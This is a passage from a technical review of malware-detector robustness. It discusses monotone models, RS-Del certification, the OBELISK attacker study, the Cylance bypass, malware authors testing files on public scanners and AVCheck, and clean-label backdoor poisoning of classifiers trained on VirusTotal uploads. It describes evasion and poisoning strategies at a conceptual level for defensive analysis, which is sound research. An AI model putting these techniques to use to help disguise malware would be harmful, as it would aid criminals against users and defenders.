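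A model can lose the property through its features, even if it never explicitly counts harmless content in a file's favor. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of the byte statistics in the EMBER features, where harmless additions dilute the suspicious bytes without removing any.

### What a combined detector inherits

Suppose a scanner flags a file if either a monotone rule or an ordinary model flags it. If the rule flags a file, the scanner will still flag it after any addition, even if the model's score drops to zero. This guarantee doesn't cover files that only the model flags.

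This limits the guarantee to a fairly small share of the malware. In the earlier example, public rules caught 23% of malware and adding a model raised the total to 92.3%. Even if all those rules were monotone, the guarantee would cover only a quarter of the detections.

Other ways of combining rules with a model can lose even that guarantee. If both the rule and the model must flag a file, an attacker only has to evade the model. The same is true of a pipeline that clears files with low model scores before it checks the rules, but the usual order, with signatures first, avoids this problem. A linear model that weights rule matches stays monotone as long as the rules are monotone and no weight is negative, so the negative weights that ModSec-Learn sometimes produced would break the guarantee.

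Scanner owners can sort much of a rule collection into monotone and non-monotone rules by reading the rules' conditions, without any malware samples. They can't do this with an ordinary model.

### Models that ignore harmless content

Developers can instead force the model itself to be monotone. Íncer and colleagues did this in 2018 with decision trees that used yes-or-no features of Windows programs. According to Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, the constraint lowered the detection rate by about 13%, which Íncer and colleagues regarded as the trade-off for security. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports their detection rate as 62% on a collection of over 1.1 million programs.

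The same PDF study trained monotone trees on a small collection of documents, where they averaged 99% accuracy with a false-alarm rate under 2%. An ordinary neural network reached 99.9% accuracy with a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. A false-alarm rate close to 2% would be almost thirty times the network's, even though the accuracies are similar.

This drawback arises because a monotone model can't lower a program's score when it finds harmless content. A backup program reads and encrypts a user's files, as ransomware does, but it also has a settings menu and help pages. An ordinary model can lower the program's score because of these. If the backup program has every feature that a monotone model detects in the ransomware, its score must be at least as high as the ransomware's.

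Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce this cost in MalSets, a detector for Android apps. It takes the names of an app's permissions, system functions and similar features, and a general text model turns each name into a list of numbers. Names that first appeared after training therefore still count. A small network $\phi$ then converts each list into 200 values. Ordinary neural networks in effect add up such values over all the features, so a harmless feature with a negative value can cancel a suspicious one. MalSets keeps only the largest value in each of the 200 positions:

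$$r_j = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad z = b + \sum_j w_j r_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Here $S$ is the app's set of features and $z$ is the total that determines the score. If the largest value in some position is 0.9, adding a feature with value 0.1 there leaves the maximum at 0.9, and adding one with value 1.2 raises it to 1.2. Because no weight $w_j$ is negative, neither addition can lower the total.

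The researchers used 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with labels for 400 new apps, and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table shows F1 scores, which are high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct.

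| Type of model | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Ordinary detections that the attack evaded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

The attack evaded none of the monotone models' detections. Monotonicity mathematically guarantees this outcome, so the result confirms that the researchers built the models correctly. They calculated how each addition would change the features instead of building every modified app.

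Taking the largest value isn't enough by itself, as the 96.5% shows. Some of the 200 values indicate harmlessness, and an attacker can raise those if the model is allowed to give them negative weights. Constraining only the output layer of the ordinary neural network was even worse, because the attack still evaded every detection and the F1 score fell to 17.5.

Herzog and colleagues say that MalSets loses the smallest share of its F1 score when made monotone, 20.2% compared with 22.8% for the linear model. However, MalSets loses more points, 9.7 compared with 6.9. It does best among the monotone detectors largely because its unconstrained version was already the best of all.

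The constraint's value depends on how much malware attackers modify. In another experiment, they modified all of it, and the modified apps could enter the monthly training data. The unconstrained version learned to catch many of these apps, but its F1 score fell from 48.1 to 36.7, or to 30.3 if the attacker kept adding code until the detector misclassified the app with high confidence. MalSets stayed at 38.4. An owner who expects few such attacks would do better with the unconstrained version.

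### Features that attackers can't lower

Gimenez and colleagues, at the research institutes Inria in France and CISPA in Germany, start from what an attacker can do to a file. Defences for image recognition usually assume that an attacker makes only small changes, since people would notice large ones. Users don't normally look at a program's bytes, so a malware author can make changes of any size as long as the program still works.

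In their framework, one writes down a set $M$ of available changes. Program $P'$ is reachable from $P$ if some sequence of changes in $M$ turns $P$ into $P'$. A detector with features $\phi$, score $f$ and threshold $\tau$ is robust if, for every reachable $P'$,

$$f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \implies f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau$$

Monotone detectors qualify because a monotone model's score never falls when its features rise. If no change in $M$ can lower any feature, then no change in $M$ can lower the score. The set $M$ can include changes other than additions, so the guarantee is broader than the one for simple pattern rules, provided that someone can find suitable features.

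They also show the converse, that any robust detector amounts to a monotone one after some processing of its features. Their proof assumes that a robust detector's score never falls, but their definition allows it to fall if it stays above the threshold. The result still holds for the yes-or-no verdict. However, the proof builds the new features from the output of a detector that is already robust, so it doesn't help in finding one.

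To apply the idea, the researchers picked 40 features that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections and the number of functions a program imports. They trained models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign files and tested them on 55,000 malicious files from other malware families and 4,611 benign ones. They then ran eight attacks, limited to a minute each, on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%.

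| Features | Decision trees | AUC | Files that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 40 chosen by hand | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |

A monotone model on EMBER features was no more robust than an ordinary one, because attackers can lower many of the features. Most of the gain in robustness came from the hand-picked features. With them, adding the monotone constraint stopped only two more of the 200 files from evading detection and lowered AUC by 16 points. The constraint also gives a guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet, but few owners would accept that drop in AUC to get it.

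The researchers therefore also built ERDALT, which learns which features to combine from 1,033 examples of modified malware. For example, if an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent, one count falls and another rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT looks for combinations that none of the known changes can lower and gives them to a monotone neural network. On EMBER features, it reached an AUC of 93.0%, and 96% of the files resisted all attacks, compared with 91.6% and 82% for an ordinary network.

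ERDALT has a guarantee only if the developer knows every possible effect of an attack on the features, so the researchers call it "empirically" robust. A simpler method with no guarantee did better in their test. They discarded every feature that an example attack had lowered and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. The random forest reached an AUC of 95.2% and resisted every attack.

### Deleting almost the whole file

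Another kind of guarantee covers a limited number of changes anywhere in the file. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, count the bytes that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. They train a version of MalConv on files from which most of the bytes have been deleted at random. To classify a file, their system makes a thousand copies, deletes bytes from each in the same way, runs the model on what remains and takes a majority vote.

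Suppose the system deletes each byte with probability $p$, and the attacker replaces $r$ bytes. In a share $p^r$ of the copies, all the replaced bytes are gone, and those copies are the same as copies of the original file. Even if every other copy fools the model, the share of votes for "malicious" can't fall below

$$\mu - (1 - p^r)$$

where $\mu$ is the share for the original. If the original got every vote and $p$ is 99.5%, the lower limit is just above one half for 138 replaced bytes and just below it for 139. Huang and colleagues prove that insertions and deletions are no worse than replacements. The system has to estimate $\mu$ from a sample of copies, so each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

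The tests used two collections. Sleipnir2 combines public malware with programs from a Windows 7 installation, and VTFeed consists of files submitted to VirusTotal over two weeks.

| Collection | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median guarantee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | None |
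| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

In the paper's headline result, the system classified 91% of files from Sleipnir2 correctly with a guarantee against any 128 byte changes. Accuracy fell only slightly on Sleipnir2, much less than on VTFeed, but missed malware rose from 1.8% to about 7% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Speed is also a problem. Making a thousand copies of a one-megabyte file took about nine seconds with unoptimised code, roughly as long as OBELISK's emulator needed per file.

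An owner can shift the vote threshold to protect malicious verdicts more strongly than benign ones. On Sleipnir2, this raised the median guarantee for malware from 137 to 578 bytes without increasing errors, but the guarantee for benign files fell to 10 bytes. This is usually a good tradeoff because malware authors want to avoid detection.

The attack that adds sections from harmless programs changed a median of 2.1 megabytes, about 15,000 times the 137 bytes the guarantee covers. When Huang and colleagues tested this attack against the defense, with 97% of the bytes deleted, the attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 54.1% on Sleipnir2 but rose from 76.2% to 100% on VTFeed. The guarantee does cover many of the changes made by two attacks on file headers, but these attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time against the undefended model.

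Pattern rules and RS-Del have almost opposite strengths. When Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of YARA rules on files from VTFeed, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each. Changing those few bytes can defeat a rule that would still match after megabytes of additions, whereas RS-Del can tolerate the small change but not the additions. A scanner that used both methods would still have no guarantee against an attacker who combined the small change and the additions in the same file.

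### Packing, rewriting and removal

A packed file is compressed or encrypted, so it no longer contains the patterns that a rule looks for. It isn't the original with content added, and it differs from the original by far more than a few hundred bytes. A scanner may recover the match if its unpacker can restore the original content.

Rewriting code causes the same problem when it replaces the instructions that a rule or model recognises. One attack in the RS-Del tests moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file and changes a median of 17.2 kilobytes. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack still succeeded on 56.7% of the Sleipnir2 files and 74.5% of the VTFeed files, down from 73.8% and 94.1% without the defence.

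The guarantee for monotone rules doesn't cover removing the matched pattern, even if the pattern is only a line of text that the program doesn't need. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation (disguising code or names) from their guarantee for the same reason. Gimenez and colleagues could include some of these changes in $M$ in their framework, but only if the changes can't lower the value of any feature. They picked their features by hand, assuming that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. This is plausible for criminals who rent malware, but its developers can remove imported functions and rebuild the program.

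A certified verdict can still be wrong. RS-Del can classify a malicious file as benign and certify that result, in which case the attacker doesn't need to change the file to evade the detector.

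## What attackers gain from published rules and shared scanners

The guarantees for monotone rules and for RS-Del hold even if the attacker knows everything about the detector. Few scanners have such guarantees, so an attacker's chances usually depend on how much they can find out.

### Rules, models and verdicts

Someone who has a scanner's rules can read exactly what each one tests for. They can also run the rules on their own computer as often as they like without anyone noticing.

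Attackers can use a copy of the learned detector as privately as they can use published rules, but the copy is much harder to read. It gives a score for every version of a file, which is enough to guide an automatic search, but a total from a thousand decision trees doesn't show which features of the file produced it. The copy may also lack the threshold above which a file is classed as malware.

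An attacker who can't read a scanner's rules can still submit files to it and look at the verdicts. Each submission reveals very little, takes time and may leave a copy of the malware with whoever runs the scanner, but a large number of verdicts can reveal much more. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) describes an experiment with 23,184 Android apps and six kinds of change, such as packing an app or signing it again. The researchers collected 971,000 VirusTotal reports from over 70 engines on the original and changed apps, and used the differences to infer how the engines detect malware.

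VirusTotal reports link to the source of any crowdsourced rule that matched, so a malware author who uploads a file may get the text of the rule that detected it as well as the verdict.

### Four attackers against OBELISK

In their 2026 study, Ponte and colleagues measured what an attacker gains from the rules and from the static model. They tested OBELISK, with its 236 public rules, against four attackers:

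| What the attacker has | What the attacker practises on |
|---|---|
| Neither rules nor model | A public model with similar features |
| The rules | The rules and the public model |
| The static model | OBELISK's static model |
| The rules and the static model | Both |

The researchers consider these attackers realistic because vendors often install signatures and static models on customers' computers, where an attacker could extract them. None of the attackers has the behavior model, which a vendor may keep in the cloud, or knows OBELISK's thresholds.

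All four attackers started with the same 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families. They could only add content, either sections from harmless programs or a little data at the end of the file. Attackers who had the rules avoided adding anything that would trigger one. Each attacker tried several kinds of addition, and the researchers counted a file as missed if any version got past the whole system.

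In the standard configuration, the rules stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. Having the static model made little difference to these percentages. Ponte and colleagues conclude that signatures are effective only if the deployed set stays secret.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that knowing the rules helped the attackers avoid new matches. They couldn't remove anything from their malware, so they couldn't get rid of existing matches. OBELISK's rules catch somewhat more than a quarter of unmodified malware, which is close to the 25% that remained, although the 700 files are a different mix. Most of the other 50 points were therefore probably accidental matches with the added content.

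Ponte and colleagues argued in 2025 that attackers couldn't realistically foresee such matches. The attackers of 2026 seem to have foreseen them once they had the rules. They may not even have needed the rules, since content from Windows files never triggered one. This is partly because the researchers had already discarded every rule that matched a Windows system file in the training data.

All 236 rules came from public repositories, so the attackers described as not knowing the rules were missing only the list of those OBELISK used. A real attacker could avoid content that matches any public rule, without knowing which ones a particular scanner uses.

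Later stages may have caught some of the malware, so the drop from 75% to 25% also doesn't mean that another half of it got through. Ponte and colleagues don't explain which stage they credit when different versions of a file are caught at different stages, but they report that better-informed attackers more often evaded both their practice target and the complete system.

In another respect, the test understates what attackers can gain from reading rules, because it didn't include changes to the malware's source code. A malware author who has that code can often remove the text that a rule looks for, which could reduce even the remaining 25%.

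### Two thresholds instead of one

OBELISK's standard version stops early only for an alarm or an allowlist match. The faster versions use two thresholds and skip the emulator when the static model is confident either way. If the static model gives a file the score $s$, and the owner has chosen a small number $\delta$, the outcome is

$$
\begin{cases}
\text{benign} & \text{if } s \le \delta \\
\text{run the emulator} & \text{if } \delta < s < 1-\delta \\
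\text{malicious} & \text{if } s \ge 1-\delta
\end{cases}
$$

Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values of $\delta$, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. At the largest value, the static model clears files with scores up to 3.7% and flags those with scores of at least 96.3%. At the smallest, it classifies only files with scores below 0.01% or above 99.99%.

They combined the twelve values with three ways of training the models. Together with the standard version, this makes 37 configurations.

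| Version | Training files for the static model | Training reports for the behavior model | Thresholds for the static model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All | All | One |
| OBV1 | All | All | Two |
| OBV2 | Those the rules and allowlist leave | All | Two |
| OBV3 | Those the rules and allowlist leave | Those on files that the static model is unsure about | Two |

Skipping the emulator had helped on ordinary files, but the standard version was the most robust against almost every attacker, and it tied for first against the attacker who had only the static model. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, and OBV3 was last.

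With $\delta$ at 0.037, attackers could get past OBV3 by lowering the static score far enough to skip the emulator.

OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust when $\delta$ was between about 0.003 and 0.005, not at the smallest values. This is probably because lowering $\delta$ also raises the upper threshold. If a modified file still has a static score of 98%, the system flags it immediately when $\delta$ is 0.037 but sends it to the emulator when $\delta$ is 0.0001. The less accurate behavior model then makes the final decision and may clear the file. The standard version avoids this problem because its static model can raise an alarm at an ordinary threshold rather than one close to 100%.

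The attackers in the study didn't know $\delta$. An attacker who knew it could keep adding content until the score fell below $\delta$, so the faster versions may be weaker than these tests suggest.

Even failed attacks slowed OBELISK down, because larger files take longer to process and more of them reached the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether someone could use this to overload a scanner.

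They also acknowledge that their results are an upper limit on robustness, because they never tested an attack's changes against the complete pipeline while the attack was running. Waiting for the emulator after every change would have taken too long with 700 files and 37 configurations. But a criminal may have only one program to disguise, and could make 400 attempts in 54 minutes at 8.1 seconds each.

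The researchers recommend the standard version to owners who care most about detection and robustness and can wait several seconds for a verdict. For owners who have plenty of training time but need fast verdicts, they recommend OBV1 with $\delta$ at about 0.003. For owners without one overriding need, they suggest OBV3 with the same $\delta$ as a compromise. Its detection of modified malware was on average less than 10% below the standard version's, and it takes far fewer resources to train.

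### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In 2025, Ponte and colleagues found that rules combined with a model trained on fewer files resisted modified malware better than a model trained on all the files. In 2026, they found that training on fewer files made OBELISK less robust.

The 2025 study changed the rules and the training data together, whereas every version of OBELISK has the same rules. Suppose adding rules changes the detection of modified malware by $a$ percentage points, and removing training files changes it by $b$. If the two effects add, the 2025 study measured $a+b$ and the 2026 study measured $b$. The results are consistent if $b$ is negative but $a$ is large enough to make $a+b$ positive.

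The studies also differ in which models lost training data. The 2025 system had no behavior model, so only its static model lost training files. The closest OBELISK comparison is between OBV1 and OBV2, which rank together in robustness, so this change probably reduced robustness only modestly. The weakest version was OBV3, whose behavior model had also lost up to 95% of its training reports.

The size of either effect could still differ between the studies because they used different rules. The researchers pruned OBELISK's rules, but in 2025 they kept rules that misfired, partly because removing them might have given the combined system an unfair advantage.

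If training must use fewer resources, the evidence favors removing files from the static model's training set before removing reports from the behavior model's.

### The Cylance bypass

Outsiders have also learned enough about a commercial model to evade it. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), researchers at Skylight Cyber worked out some of the properties that the neural network in Cylance PROTECT's antivirus component relied on. They found that appending certain strings to a malicious file usually made the product classify it as benign.

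The researchers reported that the attack worked on about 85% of the malicious files they tested, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The malware itself stayed the same, so an attacker needed neither its source code nor much skill.

Combining several models didn't protect Cylance from the attack. Its design included an unusual way of recognising approved programs, and the model relied too heavily on specific details. Unlike a monotone detector, it counted harmless-looking content in a file's favour, and anyone could add such content.

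Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019 and deployed a fix three days later. The fix removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when some features had a disproportionate influence. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the strings the researchers had used, but thought the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar attacks. It also warned that the same method would probably work on other companies' machine-learning detectors.

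It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, which makes sense here because added strings don't stop a monotone rule from matching. Keeping the model's features secret had offered limited protection because outsiders recovered them.

### Testing malware on shared scanners

A malware author who can't recover a model can upload a file to VirusTotal and get verdicts from dozens of engines at once. Huang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, tried to measure how often this happens. They analyzed information about 153 million submissions over 102 days, starting in October 2015, and looked for people uploading successive versions of their own Android malware.

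A fast classifier first used only details such as file names, upload times and verdicts to pick 3,078 suspicious submitters out of 85,899 who had uploaded Android files. The researchers then analyzed the files themselves. For example, they treated an app modified less than a day before it was uploaded as evidence of development, since malware found in the wild has usually taken longer to spread and attract attention. This left 1,623 submitters in 83 countries, with 13,855 samples.

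The researchers manually checked 406 submitters and found only two mistakes. But not everyone on the list was a criminal. Thirteen accounts belonged to someone at a university in Singapore who was testing antivirus engines and later presented the findings at a security conference.

The researchers found 99 series of uploads in which a later version triggered fewer engines than an earlier one. In 45 of these, the number fell to zero, and in 26 of those the fall took only about 20 to 30 minutes. Most submitters' uploads show no such decline, partly because about 64% of the samples triggered no engine on first upload.

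These uploads give antivirus companies a chance to study malware before its author releases it. Analysts examined 890 of the undetected samples and concluded that all were malicious, though they identified many by their similarity to known malware. Huang and colleagues rescanned 7,789 undetected files over about three weeks, and fewer than 500 gained a detection. The researchers had begun reporting samples to other vendors before they stopped rescanning.

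Malware authors can also use a public sandbox to test how their programs behave under observation. In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues examined submissions to Anubis, a sandbox that received over 32 million between 2006 and 2013. They discarded bulk uploads and files that others had already seen, then grouped similar files submitted within days of each other. A model flagged 3,038 groups as probable development.

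In one group, somebody submitted three versions of a trojan in less than fifteen minutes. The second added a check for the delay caused by the sandbox's monitoring and stopped running if it detected one. The third changed only how long the delay had to be to trigger the check. Some other groups consisted of programs with no harmful function that collected information about the sandbox and sent it out.

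These uploads also gave defenders clues. A sandbox operator who saw the three versions together could learn about the new trick before it appeared in released malware. The final version alone might have produced only a short, uninformative report, because the program would have stopped early.

Graziano and colleagues also searched the database for files from twelve well-known attack campaigns. They found at least one file from each, uploaded between one month (Stuxnet) and 44 months (Regin) before the campaign became public. They don't claim that the attackers uploaded these files, since the malware was already in circulation. Several came from US universities, which may have collected them automatically.

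The paper concludes that these samples went unnoticed. Graziano later clarified in a blog post for Cisco that security companies usually detected such threats within hours, but mislabeled the files and didn't connect them with a campaign. If so, better analysis of the existing uploads might have helped more than additional uploads.

### AVCheck and private testing

Both studies use data about a decade old. A malware author who knows that VirusTotal shares uploads with antivirus companies has good reason to test elsewhere, and Huang and colleagues mention that police in England had already arrested two people suspected of building a private multi-engine scanner for malware writers.

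A much larger case followed in May 2025, when an international police operation took AVCheck offline. CyberScoop (2025) described it as a service that criminals used to check whether antivirus tools could detect their malware. The Dutch police called it one of the most widely used services of its kind in the world, according to INCIBE's summary of their statement in *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*.

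Unlike an ordinary shared scanner, AVCheck let criminals test their files "without raising alarms", according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. A malware author could see many verdicts without giving antivirus companies an early copy of the file.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the US Justice Department, working with Dutch and Finnish authorities, had seized four domains and a server. Some of the domains offered "crypting", which disguises malware to make it harder for antivirus programs to detect. A customer could disguise a file with a crypting service and then test it on AVCheck. Tech Monitor reported that, before the shutdown, police had put a fake login page on AVCheck that warned users about the legal risks.

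The case is good evidence that criminals value private testing, but it doesn't show how much more malware got through because of it. It also weakens the argument for closing or heavily restricting shared scanners. Careful criminals could move to private services or install several antivirus programs on their own computers, while defenders would lose the uploads from everyone else.

Private testing also has limits. An attacker who disconnects an antivirus program from the internet to keep the malware secret doesn't see the checks that the vendor runs in its cloud. A clean result is then weak evidence that the malware would evade a pipeline whose last stage runs there.

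### When to publish a rule

The argument for keeping rules secret assumes that malware authors pay attention to them, that reading a rule makes it easier to evade, and that attackers can't easily get the same information elsewhere.

The demand for services like AVCheck makes it plausible that at least some attackers care enough to read public rules. How much this helps them depends on what the rule looks for. If it looks for a message that the malware doesn't need, the malware's author may be able to delete the message in minutes. Reading a rule that looks for code that does the malware's main work shows the author what has to change, but doesn't make the change easy.

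The weakest assumption is that attackers have no source of information other than published rules. They may be able to extract private rules from a product on a customer's computer, and they can use scanner verdicts to check whether a new version of their malware is still detected. Secrecy is more likely to delay them than to stop them. A private rule should still stay effective longer on average than a published one, because attackers have to work out what it tests for.

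One argument for publishing rules is that they protect more people, and this is clearly right for organizations that can't afford analysts or a commercial feed. Another is that other experts can correct the rules, but expecting them to do so is often too optimistic, given the misfiring rules and outdated copies in public repositories.

A simple calculation shows how reach and lifetime compare. If a rule protects $n$ computers for $L$ days before malware authors adapt, then

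$$\text{protection in computer-days} = n \times L$$

Suppose a private rule protects 10,000 computers for 200 days, and the same rule, if published, would protect 100,000 computers for 30 days before malware authors adapted to it. These invented figures give 2 million computer-days of protection for the private rule and 3 million for the public one. Publishing the rule provides more protection only if malware authors take more than 20 days to adapt. If they adapted in 10 days, the public rule would provide only 1 million computer-days, and secrecy would be better.

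Nobody seems to have measured these lifetimes for a matched set of public and private rules, so we can't say which policy is generally better. The OBELISK experiment compares attackers with and without the rules, but it doesn't show how quickly real malware authors respond after publication.

Delayed release tries to get some of both benefits. In the example, the owner could keep the rule private for 60 days and then publish it. If malware authors hadn't adapted before publication and took another 30 days afterwards, the total would be

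$$10{,}000 \times 60 + 100{,}000 \times 30 = 3.6 \text{ million}$$

This is more than either of the other policies provides, but the formula weights all days equally. During the delay, 90,000 computers would have no rule. If the malware infected most of its victims in the first week, publishing immediately would be better, even if the rule became useless soon afterwards. A delay makes more sense for a slow espionage campaign with few targets. Once published, the rule could still help investigators search old files for earlier infections.

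Scanner owners can also use private rules alongside public ones. The public rules would catch malware whose authors haven't checked those rules, and some of the private rules might catch malware whose authors have. The private rules have to look for something different from the public ones, because if a public and a private rule depend on the same line of text, an author who removes it evades both.

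Owners could decide what to withhold by considering how easily someone could evade each rule after reading it. Publication weakens rules with size limits or exceptions for legitimate programs more than it weakens rules that recognise code the malware needs.

VirusTotal could similarly report that a community rule matched but delay linking to the rule's text. Malware authors would then learn less from a test upload. But someone whose legitimate program triggered a bad rule would also find it harder to learn why, and the rule's author might hear about the mistake later.

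## Poisoned samples and borrowed labels

A file uploaded to a shared scanner can end up in the training data for a later machine-learning detector. This gets new malware to defenders quickly, but it also gives outsiders some influence over what the detector learns.

### From upload to training label

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how files usually reach a malware classifier's training set. A user, who may be an attacker, submits a file to a shared scanner such as VirusTotal. A security company acquires the file and the engines' verdicts, often adds a small set of files that its own staff have vetted, and trains a model on the result. Examining every file by hand isn't practical because a good model needs tens to hundreds of millions of files.

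VirusTotal doesn't decide whether a file is malicious, as *Maat* (2020), a study of labels for Android apps, points out. Whoever builds the dataset gets dozens of verdicts and has to turn them into one label. The usual method is a threshold. If $v_i$ is 1 when engine $i$ flags the file and 0 when it doesn't, the file counts as malicious when

$$\sum_i v_i \ge t$$

In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) looked at how 115 academic papers chose $t$. Fifty papers labelled a file as malicious if at least one engine flagged it, nine required two to four engines, and fifteen required a fixed number of five or more. Ten used only a hand-picked set of engines, but the sets differed between papers. All but eleven papers used verdicts from a single point in time, although engines' verdicts change over time. Companies rarely publish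 their own labelling rules.

An outsider's influence varies along the route:

| Step | Who decides | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Anyone | Which files arrive, how many and when |
| Scanning | Antivirus vendors | Verdicts, by submitting files that the engines misjudge |
| Labelling | Whoever builds the dataset | Nothing directly, but common thresholds are easy to guess |
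| Selection | The detector's developer | How useful or typical a file looks |
| Training | The detector's developer | Nothing, except through the files and their labels |

### Wrong labels, blurred boundaries and backdoors

In a wrong-label attack, malware enters the training data labelled as benign, or harmless software enters it labelled as malicious. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because malware that fewer than $t$ engines recognise automatically gets the wrong label. Malware that evades current engines can therefore poison a model trained later.

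An attacker can also blur the boundary between malware and harmless software by submitting files that lie close to it, such as harmless programs with many of the features of malware, or damaged malware that no longer runs. The labels on these files may be correct or merely debatable. A model trained on them may produce more false alarms or more misses on similar files. This can make a detector worse, but it doesn't give the attacker a reliable way to get a particular file through.

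In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a marker, an unusual but harmless combination of features, and puts it into many benign programs. If the marker is rare elsewhere, the model learns to associate it with harmless software. The attacker later puts the same marker into malware. Suppose the malware would otherwise have a total of 2.2 and a score of about 0.90, as in the first section's example. If the model has learned to subtract 4 when the marker is present, the total falls to −1.8 and the score to about 0.14.

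The marked programs in the training data are harmless, so "benign" is the correct label. Expert review of each file, a stricter threshold or a later rescan wouldn't change it. The model is misled by a pattern across many of these files. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. Severi and colleagues consider it practically the only option for an attacker who can upload files but can't control the engines that label them.

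A combined detector has some protection against poisoning. Poisoned training data doesn't affect its signatures, and a monotone model is safe from markers made of added content, whatever data the model was trained on.

### Two backdoor studies from 2020

Severi and colleagues tested backdoors on models for Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. They found influential features by using a method for explaining a model's decisions. They also gave their simulated attackers different kinds of access. The most powerful could alter the training data almost freely. Others saw only part of the data, didn't know the type of model, or could make only changes that left a program working.

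Lecture slides from Northeastern University, where two of the researchers worked, report "significant damage" to the detection of marked Windows malware when 1% of the training data was poisoned with a 17-feature marker. Poisoning more data or using a larger marker made the attack more successful, and the model's performance on ordinary files barely changed.

One percent of a ten-million-file training set is 100,000 files, about a tenth of the new files VirusTotal received each day in late 2021. That is a lot for one person to upload, but not for a well-funded group. The attacker would also need the developer to select those files for training.

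Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, tried to make a model miss one piece of malware carrying a marker while still detecting the rest of its family, so that the defender wouldn't notice the attack. Their attacker could add benign files to public sources but couldn't change labels or interfere with training.

The detection rate fell from 99.23% to as low as 0%, depending on the amount of poison. Reaching 0% required poisoning a little under 4% of the training data in the best case and about 7.5% on average. The researchers estimate that complete success against a real vendor would require a few million files. Three million is about as many new files as VirusTotal receives in three days. Somebody would surely notice that many arriving in so short a time, but spread over a year they would make up less than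 1% of submissions.

Shapira and colleagues therefore also considered an attacker who gets the marker into a popular code library. Other developers would then build the library into their own programs, and unsuspecting people would upload some of those programs to VirusTotal. The attacker would avoid the mass upload, but the library's maintainers would have to accept the contribution.

They also argue that the attack by Severi and colleagues becomes far less effective under realistic constraints. Severi and colleagues did test such constraints, and built a tool that adds markers to Windows programs without breaking them, so the two groups seem to disagree only about how well the attack works in practice.

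Neither group found a complete defence. Severi and colleagues tried several and struggled most with marked files that resembled ordinary benign software, which is itself very diverse. Shapira and colleagues proposed testing a new model separately on each malware family. They report that this detects up to 99.23% of attacks on whole families but fails against attacks on a single file. The figure is identical to the detection rate before poisoning, so one of the two may be a copying error. They also suggested looking for files that a network trained on benign software reproduces badly, or that activate a model in unusual ways. They thought the second idea was more promising but described neither as finished.

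### The same samples with different labels

A backdoor requires planning, but malware modified only to evade detection can also poison a model. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured how much this poisoning depends on labels. They used five programs to produce about 78,000 modified malware files, in one dataset organised by family and another by type, such as trojan or spyware. They added some of these files to the training data of a tree model and tested the retrained model on others.

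The experiment varied the share of training data that was modified malware, from 0.1% to 20%, and the share $\tau$ of those files that were mislabeled, from none to all. The symbol $\tau$ stands for transfer because, if a separate detector supplies the labels, modified files that also fool that detector enter the training data as benign.

On the family dataset, the original model missed 26.1% of the modified malware. When modified files made up 0.5% of the training data and were all mislabeled, the retrained model missed 92.8%. Training on the same kinds of files with correct labels generally made the model harder to evade.

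Files modified by the same program tend to share features, such as harmless content taken from the same donor files. A model trained on these files with malicious labels can learn to treat the shared features as suspicious. If the files are labelled harmless instead, the features work much like a backdoor marker, even though nobody designed them as one.

It took surprisingly few wrong labels to cause harm. On the family dataset, the model improved if a tenth of the labels were wrong, apart from small fluctuations, but got worse if a fifth were. Suppose the model can't tell the correctly labelled files from the others. Its best estimate for each of them is then the share labelled malicious:

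$$s \approx 1-\tau$$

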